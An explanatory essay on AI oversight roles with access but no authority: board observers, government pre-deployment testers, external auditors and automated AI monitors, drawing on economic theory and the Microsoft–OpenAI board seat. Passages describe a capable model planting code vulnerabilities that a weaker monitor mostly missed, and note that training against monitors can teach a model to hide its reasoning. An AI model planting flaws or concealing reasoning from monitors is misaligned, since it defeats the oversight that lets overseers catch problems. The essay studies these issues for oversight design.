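# Access without control in AI oversight: board observers, government testers, auditors and monitors

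## Four roles that see but do not decide

AI oversight depends partly on people and AI models that may look at a company's confidential work but have no say in what the company does with it, including whether a model goes on sale. Government scientists test AI models before the public can use them. Investors send nonvoting representatives to board meetings, and outside auditors read internal safety records. Some AI models now check the work of other AI models.

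Suppose a government tester finds, a week before a launch, that a new model can walk a novice through an attack on a hospital's network. She can send the company a written report and brief her superiors. The executive who receives the report can postpone the launch, order stronger safeguards or go ahead as planned, and nothing in the arrangement between them obliges him to stop the release. The British government's testing body, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), stated this limit on its role early on, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. It described itself as "not a regulator" and "ultimately not responsible for release decisions" about the systems it tests (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

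### Access, authority and veto

Access is permission to see, run or ask about something, such as by reading a board paper, testing an unreleased model or interviewing an engineer. Authority is the right to make or block a decision, such as whether to release a model. A veto is authority only to block a decision. For example, a regulator that must license a model before launch has a veto, because it can refuse the model but cannot order the company to build a different one. An observer has access but no authority. The examined party is the company or AI model that the observer looks at.

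The person with the right to decide is not always the person who decides in practice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, "the effective control over decisions". In their model, a superior can overrule her subordinate but may know far less than he does. If their aims are close enough, she does best to approve his proposal, because her own choice might turn out worse. He then has real authority while she keeps formal authority. Aghion and Tirole think this is common. Shareholders have limited control over their boards, executives may dominate those boards, and executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

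An observer can gain real authority through trust. If a company's leaders trust a tester and lack the time or skill to check her work, her report may decide whether a model is released, even if her contract gives her no power over that decision. But the leaders can withdraw that trust. A chief executive who dislikes a finding can ask for a second opinion or ignore the finding, whereas a regulator's refusal to allow the release would still stand.

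### From training to release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model whose performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore drop out of the category without changing, because newer models surpass it. The paper uses capability rather than computing power or research spending because capability bears more directly on risk. It also argues that people understand the newest and most capable systems least.

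A developer first trains such a model on large amounts of text and other data, which gives it general abilities, and then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Nobody fully knows what the model can do until someone tests it. The developer's staff measure its abilities, including whether it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and add safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. Any outside testers the developer invites usually work during this period. The developer then decides whether to release the model to everyone, offer it to selected customers, delay it or keep it in-house.

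These stages overlap. Employees may use a model in their own work well before customers do, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. An examination timed to the public launch comes too late to inform the decision to use the model internally.

The time available before launch can also be short. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, so under this scheme the government can examine a model but cannot block its release.

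Much of the evidence from this period stays confidential, sometimes for good reason. A detailed account of a model's safeguards helps people who want to break them, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how a model might contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. UK AISI keeps its test methods secret so that nobody can manipulate the results. Training methods are also valuable to competitors. But secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. An observer with access to the full record can therefore tell whether a safety report omits dangerous information or bad news about the company, while a member of the public cannot.

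Sometimes even the rules of access are secret. CBS News reported in September 2026 that the White House had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

### The four roles

A board observer attends a company's board meetings and receives its papers but has no vote. Usually an investor appoints the observer under a contract with the company. Gasaway and Winter, in *The Board Observer*, explain that the observer may ask questions and join the discussion, but only the directors decide. Unlike directors, an observer owes the company no fiduciary duties (legal obligations of care and loyalty), so the duty to keep secrets comes mainly from the contract, which also determines what the observer may pass on. Companies often withhold trade secrets and legal advice, the latter because showing it to a non-director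 can destroy its legal protection. Board observers are common in start-ups. In one industry survey, 82% of the venture capital funds used them, though Packin and Alon-Beck (2026), in *The Impact Observer*, caution that the surveys they draw on are small and self-selected. Microsoft held an observer seat at OpenAI until 2024. An observer can gain real authority, however. Packin and Alon-Beck write that if directors grow accustomed to acting on an outsider's instructions, courts in most common-law countries may treat that outsider as a "shadow director".

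Government testers work for public bodies, chiefly UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. They mainly do pre-deployment testing, examining models before release to customers or the public. The government employs the testers, but the developer gives them access. CAISI has agreements with five developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on updated terms.

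Developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, so testers can see what the models could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports "privileged access" to how companies develop their models. Its methods range from automated question sets to experiments that measure how much a model helps a novice with a harmful task.

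Testers report to the developer and to other parts of government, but share less with the public. UK AISI aims to publish a selection of its results, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The developer decides about release and can refuse to admit the testers. In September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. Two months earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had called for a regulator with powers to compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's summary of its report, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The responsible minister defended the voluntary system in August without ruling out legislation, according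 to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

An external auditor is an outside organisation that checks a developer's safety claims using non-public information. The developer engages the auditor, typically under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees. Auditors can examine the organisation as well as the model, for instance whether managers pressed a safety team to sign off early. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to training processes, governance records and staff interviews, and to give each audit an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence its conclusions deserve. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in the idea, but they acknowledge that most third-party assessments still rest on public information, and that developers who do open their records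 can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Under their proposal, a company's board and executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases, while everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version.

An automated monitor is software, usually another AI model, that reads what a model writes and does and flags what looks harmful. The model is the party being examined, and the developer or customer running it decides what the monitor reads and who receives the flags. Many designs use a trusted monitor, an AI model thought safe enough to rely on but usually weaker than the one it watches, so it can miss problems. In an early demonstration that the AI Safety Institute described in 2024, the research group Redwood Research had a highly capable model plant vulnerabilities in computer code and asked a less capable model to find them. The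 weaker model missed about half. This was a toy experiment with long-outdated models, so the result is weak evidence about how much current monitors miss, but it is still difficult to check a more capable system with a less capable one.

Of the four roles, monitors come closest to having authority as well as access. If an engineer decides how to respond to each flag, the monitor is only an observer. But if the developer sets the system to halt whenever a flag appears, the monitor can veto the flagged action, though not the model's release.

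| Role | Timing | Depth of access | Right to publish | Who can act on a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board observer | At board meetings, for as long as the contract runs | Board papers and discussion, often without legal advice or trade secrets; no access to the model as such | None, unless the contract allows it | The directors, by vote |
| Government tester | Before release, and sometimes after | The model, often with safeguards reduced or removed; sometimes the developer's methods | Partial: UK AISI publishes a selection, and CAISI has stopped publishing | The developer; the government only through separate legal powers |
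| External auditor | At times agreed with the developer | Depends on the contract, from tests of the model to internal records and interviews | Depends on the contract; often a summary or redacted report | The company's executives and board; in some cases a regulator |
| Automated monitor | While the model works, or soon after | What the model writes and does on the tasks covered; nothing about the company's decisions | None | The staff who receive the flags, or a preset rule that halts the action |

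In every row, the company or people who work for it are best placed to act on a bad finding, but the company would also bear the losses from acting. In most cases the company must first agree to the access, and it might not invite back an observer who has become too unwelcome.

### Better decisions, false assurance and leaks

Access without authority can still improve decisions. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by UK AISI and CAISI uncovered safety problems that developers then fixed before release. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, credits its agreements with "voluntary product improvements". These reports are evidence that companies will sometimes act on findings they could have ignored. They are weaker evidence that a company would act on a finding with no quick fix, since repairing a safeguard costs much less than abandoning a launch.

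The same examination can produce false assurance, which is more confidence in safety than the examination supports. A customer who hears that a government tested a model may assume that the model passed, although there was no pass mark. In *Our First Year*, a review of UK AISI's work, two of its leaders, Ilott and Leung, insisted that AISI's tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model's safety. Even an accurate conclusion goes out of date quickly because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. If a company or its customers drop other precautions because of a clean result, they may end up less safe than they would have been without the examination.

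Access can also leak information. A board observer may work for an investor with a stake in a competitor. A tester may hold a model without its safeguards, which is more dangerous than the public version and therefore attractive to thieves. Executive Order 14409 therefore provides for cybersecurity, insider-risk and nondisclosure requirements on the government's access. Tighter limits on what observers may see and repeat reduce this danger, but they also make observers more likely to miss a serious problem, or to find one and be able to report it only to the company, which would prefer not to hear about it.

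## How information changes decisions its holder cannot make

The government tester in the hospital example cannot stop the release, but she can influence it in four ways. She can persuade the company's executives, or escalate the finding to someone with authority over them. She can publish it, so that customers, investors or legislators press the company to act. If the company wants her to endorse the model, she can refuse.

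### What each route needs

Persuasion works only if an executive believes the tester and cares enough about the harm to prevent it even at a loss to the company. It is usually the easiest route to try because the tester already reports to the company.

Escalation works only if the tester is free to tell someone who can overrule the executive. A board can overrule its chief executive, but a government can do so only under a law that gives it the power. Timing also matters, because withdrawing a model that customers rely on usually costs more than postponing its launch. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which a superior lets a subordinate go ahead but can reverse his decision later at a cost, and does so only if leaving it alone would be worse for her. A finding serious enough to delay a release may therefore not be serious enough to undo one. Telling several authorities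 at once may not help, since each may leave the work to the others. Aghion and Tirole find this free riding among owners who share the benefits of supervision, though they note that extra supervisors can also make it more likely that one learns the truth.

Testers can influence a company by publishing a finding only if they have the right to publish and an audience that can hurt the company, such as customers who could take their business elsewhere. They must also be able to explain the finding without teaching attackers the method, and an account vague enough to be safe may be hard for anyone to check. Publication would have more influence if the company had a duty to respond in public.

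Refusing to endorse puts pressure on a company only if customers, insurers or regulators expect the endorsement and notice when it is missing, and if the observer sometimes withholds it. UK AISI never endorses a model's safety, so it has no endorsement to withhold. An auditor can apply this pressure if customers insist on seeing an assurance level, but a refusal puts little pressure on a company that can easily hire a more obliging auditor.

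The routes can reinforce each other. An executive listens more carefully to a tester who could go to the board or the newspapers next, though he may also share less with her.

### When executives defer to advisers

How far an executive can be persuaded depends partly on what the executive already knows. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a superior and a subordinate both try to find out which project is best. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior succeeds, she makes her own choice. If only the subordinate succeeds, she approves his proposal, so his recommendation determines the decision with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.7, this happens 56% of the time, even though he has no formal power.

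A superior who oversees too many people has less time to learn about each decision, and even less when the decision is urgent. Overload and urgency both make her more likely to approve what others propose. In a launch, the proposal usually comes from the team that built the product, and the tester is asking executives to depart from it, so urgency may work against the tester. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a subordinate whose plan does not suit his superior may even hold it back so that she has less time to examine it. They also observe that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it. A tester or board observer who first sees a model in the week of its launch is in a similar position.

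An uninformed superior who knows that some options would be disastrous, but not which ones, has one defence. She can refuse to approve any option until her subordinate shows her evidence that it is not one of them. An executive does this when she refuses to sign off a release without test results, and her refusal gives the people who run the tests some real authority.

The theory also gives a reason to doubt that observers without power will investigate thoroughly. A subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him has less to gain from investigating, so he puts in less effort. Giving him formal authority makes him work harder, though his superior loses control. Professional testers have other motives, including their reputations, but even a conscientious tester may stop investigating thoroughly if nobody has acted on her previous reports.

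### Advice that nobody can check

An executive often cannot verify what an observer tells him. A tester, for example, may call a model "seriously dangerous" based on experience she cannot easily share. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such advice can convey when the adviser and the decider want somewhat different things. Economists call it cheap talk, because the adviser gives up nothing by sending the message and is free to lie.

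In the standard version, the adviser knows a number θ, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Here the adviser is the tester, and θ can stand for how dangerous a model is. The company chooses an action *a*, the strength of its safeguards. It loses (*a* − θ)², so it wants safeguards that match the danger. The tester loses (*a* − θ − *b*)², so she always wants safeguards stronger by *b*, her bias. Both sides know *b*.

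Precise reports cannot survive in this setting. If the company took her numbers at face value, the tester would report θ + *b* to get the safeguards she prefers. The company would expect this and mark her numbers down, and she would then have reason to inflate them further. Sobel and Crawford proved that in equilibrium the adviser in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. At the boundary between two ranges, she must be indifferent between the company's responses to them. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, show that this condition makes each range 4*b* longer than the one below it. The ranges must also fit between 0 and 1, so the greatest possible number of distinguishable messages, *N*, is the largest integer for which

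2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With a bias of 0.05, the condition holds for three messages (0.6) but not for four (1.2). The tester can therefore convey three levels of danger, with cut points at 0.133 and 0.467, and the company responds to each message by choosing the midpoint of the range it indicates.

| Tester's message | Actual danger | Company's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
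| Medium | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

A tester who sees danger of exactly 0.133 wants safeguards of 0.183, which is halfway between the company's first two responses, so she gains nothing by misreporting. Even three crude messages cut the company's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016. But the number of messages falls as the bias grows, and once *b* reaches 0.25 the advice conveys nothing.

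The ranges are unequal, and "high" covers more than half the scale, so a cautious tester is least precise when she reports high danger. If the true danger is 0.95, the company still builds safeguards of only 0.733. The reverse holds for an adviser who is more lenient than the person she advises. If an auditor leans towards the company by the same 0.05 and reports to a stricter regulator, her "low" covers everything from 0 to 0.533, which makes her reports of low danger the least precise.

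In *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) gives two conditions for this kind of advice to be informative. The adviser's preferences must depend on what she knows, and she and the decision-maker must share some interests. A tester who wants every release stopped, whatever she finds, fails the first condition, so executives learn nothing from her warnings. Advice may be uninformative even when both conditions hold. If executives ignore every report, the tester has no reason to write informative ones, and the executives are then right to ignore them. A bias of 0.05 therefore allows at most three messages, and a company and its tester may end up with fewer.

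The bias can also change with events. Jain and Roy use the example of a regional manager who wants more factory capacity than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. Her reports on local conditions become less credible when the market outlook is good. Something similar could happen to a tester when a rival launches a new model. If the company becomes more eager to release its own model while her employer's standards stay the same, the gap between what the two want widens and her warnings carry less information.

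A company can learn more from biased advisers by consulting more than one. Lu (2017) finds that a decision-maker does well to choose advisers with small biases in opposite directions, although even then they do not reveal everything. The company can also commit beforehand to how it will respond to each possible report. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of an MIT graduate course that this makes more outcomes possible, because the adviser no longer has to worry about what the company will do once it knows the truth. People may also be more honest than theorists assume. In experiments by Chung and Harbaugh, most subjects were somewhat reluctant to lie, and disclosing an expert's incentives could improve communication but did not guarantee unbiased advice.

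### Evidence that others can check

Unlike a tester's opinion, a recording of the model carrying out an attack lets the company's engineers run the attack themselves. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of such evidence to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

Under the right conditions, withholding does not work either. Suppose several developers each have an audit score they can show to customers. The developer with the best score publishes it. Customers then lower their estimate of the other developers' scores, so the one with the next-best score gains by publishing too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developer with the worst score has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can infer from its silence that its score is the worst.

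A sender may not reveal what she knows if her evidence can't support what she wants the receiver to believe. Sobel considers a sender who wants the receiver to believe that a number is high. If she can prove that the number is at least its true value, the receiver learns the true value. If she can prove only that it is no higher than its true value, she usually won't want to, and the receiver may not learn it.

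Danger is easier to prove than safety. A tester who wants the company to take a danger more seriously can demonstrate a working attack, which proves that the model is at least that dangerous. A company that wants the public to feel safe has to show that the danger is no greater than some level, and a hundred failed attacks do not show this, because the next attacker may be more skilled. Assurances of safety are therefore likely to remain closer to cheap talk than alarms are, and people who receive them should ask more about the adviser's incentives.

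Unravelling also requires that the audience knows the evidence exists and that its holder can disclose it freely. AI oversight often meets neither condition. Contracts can forbid publication, a working attack may be too dangerous to publish, and customers may not know whether an audit took place. Each gives an innocent explanation for silence, which weakens both publication and the refusal to endorse. Requiring companies to announce every audit, even without its result, would remove one of these explanations.

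### Why an observer without power may learn more

So far we have assumed that the observer already has her finding. But the company holds much of the information she needs, and managers may tell a strict overseer less than one who poses no threat. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, later published in the *Journal of Finance*, analyse a chief executive who knows more about his company than the board that advises him and can overrule him.

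If a chief executive shares what he knows with the board, he gets better advice. But the board also becomes more likely to take the decision away from him, because it gains more from choosing for itself when it doesn't have to guess. He dislikes this, partly because he would choose a different project and partly because he values being in charge. The risk grows with the board's independence, since a more independent board can overrule him more easily. He therefore shares what he knows only if the board's independence is below a certain threshold. Shareholders may do better with a friendlier board that he keeps informed than with a strict one that he tells nothing.

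Adams and Ferreira then consider splitting the board in two, as some European countries do, so that one board only advises and the other only monitors. The chief executive always confides in the advisers, because they can help him and cannot overrule him. This result is the main theoretical reason to expect people without power to learn more than people with it, and most observers resemble the advisory board.

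In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate tells his superior what he knows if he gains more from her being well informed than he loses in influence over the choice. When their aims differ sharply, he keeps quiet. If she cannot overrule him, he no longer has this reason to keep quiet.

The drawback of this openness is that when the chief executive values control highly, the monitoring board, which has the power to act, learns only what it can find out for itself. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders should prefer two boards only if he values control enough. Otherwise a single board does better, because it can use the same information both to advise and to overrule him.

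The case for powerless observers also fails if the observer passes on what she learns. Adams and Ferreira assume that the advisory board tells the monitoring board nothing, and they say that with perfect communication, separating the two boards would make no real difference. A company has little reason to confide in a government tester who briefs a regulator with the power to block its models, or in one who can publish, if it fears bad headlines as much as an order to stop. The prospect of escalation therefore makes a company less open, and an observer who wants to be able to escalate and still be told things has to persuade the company that she will escalate only serious findings.

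The company must also benefit from the observers' work, because their lack of power removes one reason to hide things from them but doesn't give the company a reason to show them anything. Testers who find flaws that engineers can fix are useful to the company. A board observer sent by an investor with a stake in a competitor may not be useful, and executives can withhold information from that observer with or without a vote on the board.

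Being powerless does not help an overseer get information when executives hardly mind interference, since they would be open with a strict overseer anyway. It also matters less when the overseer does not depend on executives' goodwill. Adams and Ferreira assume that a board cannot simply punish its chief executive for withholding information, because directors may not know what to ask for. A regulator with skilled staff and a legal right to inspect a company's test logs would know better what to demand.

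These theories are about company managers and apply less directly to automated monitors. Training that penalises an AI model for what a monitor reads can teach the model to hide its reasoning, even if it does not value control.

### A worked example

Whether access is worth having depends on how often someone acts on what the observer finds, and on what the examination costs in false assurance and leaks. A simple formula puts these together:

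net benefit = *p*·*d*·*a*·*H* − *p*·(1 − *d*)·*r*·*H* − *q*·*L*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the model is dangerous | 0.1 |
| *d* | Chance that the observer detects the danger | 0.6 |
| *a* | Chance that someone acts on the finding | 0.5 |
| *H* | Harm if nobody acts | 100 |
| *r* | Extra harm from relaxed precautions after a clean result, as a share of *H* | 0.5 |
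| *q* | Chance of a leak | 0.01 |
| *L* | Cost of a leak | 50 |

These numbers are invented and show only how the parts interact. Suppose the examination prevents 3 units of harm. It adds 2 units through cases where the observer misses the danger and people drop their guard, and the expected harm from leaks is 0.5, so the net benefit is +0.5. If the company acts on only 30% of findings, the harm prevented falls to 1.8 and the net benefit to −0.7, which means the examination does more harm than good. It breaks even when the company acts on about 42% of findings.

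Better detection prevents more harm and produces fewer false all-clears. If *d* rises to 0.8, the examination breaks even when the company acts on only about 19% of findings.

Giving an observer more power can reduce the information they receive. Using the same numbers, suppose that a veto raised the chance of action from 0.5 to 0.9 but made the company more guarded, so the observer detected less. The veto would still do more good than the weaker role if *d* stayed above about 0.43, but less good if *d* fell below that.

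The formula can overstate the benefit of access because it omits the harm from false alarms, including delays to safe models, and the resources spent on the examination. It also attributes detection entirely to the observer, even for dangers that the company's own staff might have found. But it can understate the benefit too, since developers may take more care when they know someone will look. The formula also treats its quantities as independent, which they are not. Deeper access raises both the chance of detection and the chance of a leak, and a more thorough examination may leave people more relaxed after a clean result. The chance of action, *a*, probably depends on the finding too, and could be lowest for dangers that have no quick fix.

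## Board observers

A board observer is present when a company's directors make decisions. Few testers or auditors have such close access, but the role itself carries almost no rights. Gasaway and Winter point out that the directors of a Delaware corporation have a broad legal right to its information, while a board observer can demand only what a contract grants. Business Law Today's *Considerations in Drafting Board Observer Arrangements* (2014) found few cases that directly addressed a board observer's rights and duties, and the law firm Stradley Ronon advises companies and investors to define them in a detailed agreement.

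### What the contract grants

Suppose a fund invests $50 million in an AI developer and negotiates the right to appoint a board observer. The observer can ask the head of safety why a test result is missing from the board papers, but she cannot vote.

A board observer's contract will usually let her report to the fund that employs her, since that is why the fund wanted the seat, but not to the press or to other companies. If she learns that the developer is about to release a dangerous model, she can tell the fund. To tell anyone else, she needs the developer's permission or a law that protects her.

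The company can also ask her to leave a meeting. Agreements commonly allow this when directors take legal advice or discuss something in which the fund has a conflicting interest, and the company usually judges whether either condition applies. The agreement also sets when her seat ends, often when the fund sells most of its shares or the company goes public.

Investors often prefer an observer's seat to a director's. In *Board Observers*, Packin and Alon-Beck (2025) list the investors' motives, which include influence, lower risk and easier compliance with rules on competition, foreign investment and pension funds. In their later article, they call the position "liability-light". An investor who takes an observer's seat may have given up the vote willingly to avoid the responsibilities of a director.

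### No duty to the company

Directors have fiduciary duties, so they take a legal risk if they learn of a serious danger and keep quiet. A board observer who keeps quiet normally takes a much smaller risk. The best-known ruling on the difference is *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals Inc* (2019), in which the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered the case of two board observers at a company that had misled its investors.

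Tibet Pharmaceuticals was a holding company that controlled a Chinese maker of traditional Tibetan medicines. When it sold shares to the American public, the investment bank handling the sale got the right to name two board observers. The bank chose Hayden Zou, an early investor in the company, and L. McCarthy Downs, one of the bank's managing directors. Their seats would lapse once the new investors held less than 5% of the shares or the price had stayed at $24 or more for 15 trading days. Tibet Pharmaceuticals warned in its registration statement, the legal document describing the offering to buyers, that the two men could "significantly influence" the board's decisions despite having no vote. The document did not mention that the medicine maker had defaulted on a government loan and faced a judgment requiring repayment within 60 days. The public bought 3 million shares at $5.50 each. A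 state bank then auctioned the medicine maker's assets, and the share price collapsed.

The buyers sued Zou, Downs and others under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes directors and people "performing similar functions" liable for a misleading registration statement almost regardless of fault. The trial judge wanted a jury to decide whether the two men performed such functions, reasoning that a person with significant influence might matter more than a director with one vote.

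The appeals court disagreed by two votes to one. The majority said Zou and Downs were unlike directors because they could not vote, their loyalty lay with the bank, and shareholders could not vote them out. It compared them to a respected outside analyst, who might influence a board but has no power over it.

The ruling covers only Section 11, and the majority considered only how the registration statement described Zou and Downs's role, not what they did in practice. The majority also listed other laws under which investors can sue wrongdoers, including those against fraud. But Zou and Downs had already defeated every other claim against them in this case.

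Section 11 puts liability on the people best placed to make sure that a company tells investors the truth, which gives them a strong reason to check. A board observer may be just as well placed but lack that reason. An observer who reads an alarming safety report can usually stay silent without breaching any duty to the company. Lawmakers could impose such a duty, but it would make the role less attractive to investors. Packin and Alon-Beck call for more work on disclosure, liability and accountability rules for observers.

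### Microsoft's seat at OpenAI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, eventually put in more than $13 billion, and was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power for several years. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later investigated the relationship. According to its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft at first had the right to appoint a director to the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Microsoft never used that right, and its 2023 agreements with OpenAI did not include it.

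On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did. It offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and most of OpenAI's employees threatened to accept. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and most of the board would change.

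At the end of that month OpenAI announced that Microsoft would get a nonvoting seat on the new board. Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice president who worked on partnerships, took the seat. She could attend meetings and see confidential information, but could not vote on decisions, including the choice of directors.

Competition authorities soon began examining how much control Microsoft had over OpenAI. The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December 2023. The European Commission considered whether the investment fell under its merger rules and concluded by mid-2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control, but it continued to examine the partnership under other competition law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began a wider inquiry in January 2024 into deals between large cloud companies and AI developers.

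Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, telling OpenAI that the new board had made good progress and that the role was no longer necessary. Days earlier, news outlets had reported that Apple, which was adding ChatGPT to its devices, would get a similar seat for its executive Phil Schiller, but Apple never took it up. OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with partners and investors, including Microsoft, Apple, Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures. This was probably a weaker form of access for the partners, because a company that hosts a briefing chooses what to present, while a board observer normally receives the directors' own papers.

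The seat seems to have added little to Microsoft's influence. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. It traced that influence to Microsoft's money, computing power and rights to OpenAI's technology, and also found that the two companies' senior managers were in regular contact. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019, four years before Templeton attended a meeting. The CMA cited the loss of the seat as one sign that this influence had limits.

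In November 2023, Microsoft had neither a director nor an observer on OpenAI's board, yet the CMA thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. Microsoft had leverage because it could offer OpenAI's staff jobs. A board observer appointed to look after safety would have no comparable leverage unless someone gave it to them.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, partly over Templeton's seat. The case has revealed little about what she saw or said in that role. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified for two and a half hours in May 2026, and Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that a good part of his testimony was about the weekend of Altman's dismissal. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

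The *Musk v. Altman* trial showed how information can leave a boardroom through a voting director. Shivon Zilis was an OpenAI director with close personal ties to Musk, and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) described her as fundamental to the flow of information between him and the company. Zilis had a director's duties, so imposing the same duties on board observers would not guarantee that they put the company first.

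### Competition law

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US competition law, forbids one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies, with exceptions where the competing sales are small. The government does not have to prove any harm. Some investors have seen a board observer seat as a way to comply. Gasaway and Winter write that in concentrated industries, an observer seat may be the only way for a corporate investor to attend a competitor's board meetings.

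In January 2025, the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission filed the *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) in Musk's case. They argued that a person "cannot evade liability by serving as an 'observer'" on a competitor's board, and that a board observer may count as a director in certain circumstances. They also argued that resigning does not automatically end a case, partly because a company may keep using the sensitive information it obtained. They took no position on whether Microsoft had broken the law.

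Members of both parties supported this view. Two Republican members of the FTC joined the filing, and the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) disputed a different argument, about unfair competition. Ferguson became the commission's chair later that month. The law firm Cadwalader therefore described the FTC as unanimous on board observers.

The filing shows how the authorities read the law, but it does not bind a court. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for an order against shared board members. According to Fortune (2025), she noted that neither Templeton nor Microsoft director Reid Hoffman still held a seat on OpenAI's board when Musk sued. On that reasoning, she did not need to decide whether a board observer counts as a director.

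British and American officials were asking different questions, so the same nonvoting board seat could be too weak to concern the CMA and still be illegal in the United States. The CMA wanted to know whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI's policy, and a seat without a vote adds little control. In the United States, Section 8 exists partly to stop competitors from sharing secrets and coordinating their plans, which they can do without voting.

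This narrows the choice of board observers at AI companies, because many of the people best able to question a frontier developer's safety claims work for its rivals or invest in them. Developers also have reasons to keep such people out. Altman told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that certain investors in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round would lose access to its confidential information if they made more than passive investments in competitors. The court's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes him as calling this policy "industry standard".

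### How the role fails

Directors can settle a question before the meeting starts. In November 2023, the directors who dismissed Altman did not involve Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a fellow director. A board observer would have been even easier to leave out. Packin and Alon-Beck raise the possibility that observers have a chilling effect on directors, which may also encourage such private discussions. Managers also make many decisions about testing and releasing a model without taking them to the board.

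A company is most likely to exclude a board observer when a safety problem is serious. Suppose an unreleased model breaks into another company's computers. The directors will want to know who might sue and what they must tell regulators, so they will call in their lawyers. The company then has a legitimate reason to ask the board observer to leave. She may miss the part of the meeting when the directors decide whether to suspend the model.

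An observer who hears everything may still not press for caution. The investor that appointed her usually profits from a successful launch and loses money from a delay. It might still want a delay, for example if it fears an accident would destroy the company. But when its financial interest conflicts with public safety, she works for the investor, and her contract with the company rarely obliges her to warn anyone outside.

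A board observer can still do some good by asking questions. If she raises a danger with the directors, they will find it harder to claim later that they did not know about it. Unlike her, they owe the company a duty to deal with it. This works best when she has read the board papers closely and the directors have not yet made up their minds. It also depends on her caring about safety, which few investors would require of an observer.

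### OpenAI's safety seat

OpenAI created a different kind of seat when it restructured in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the restructuring in exchange for safety commitments.

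Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and cannot be a director of the for-profit company, but has "full observation rights" to attend all meetings of the for-profit board and its committees. The chair also receives everything the for-profit's directors regularly receive, and any additional information they get about AI safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same rights.

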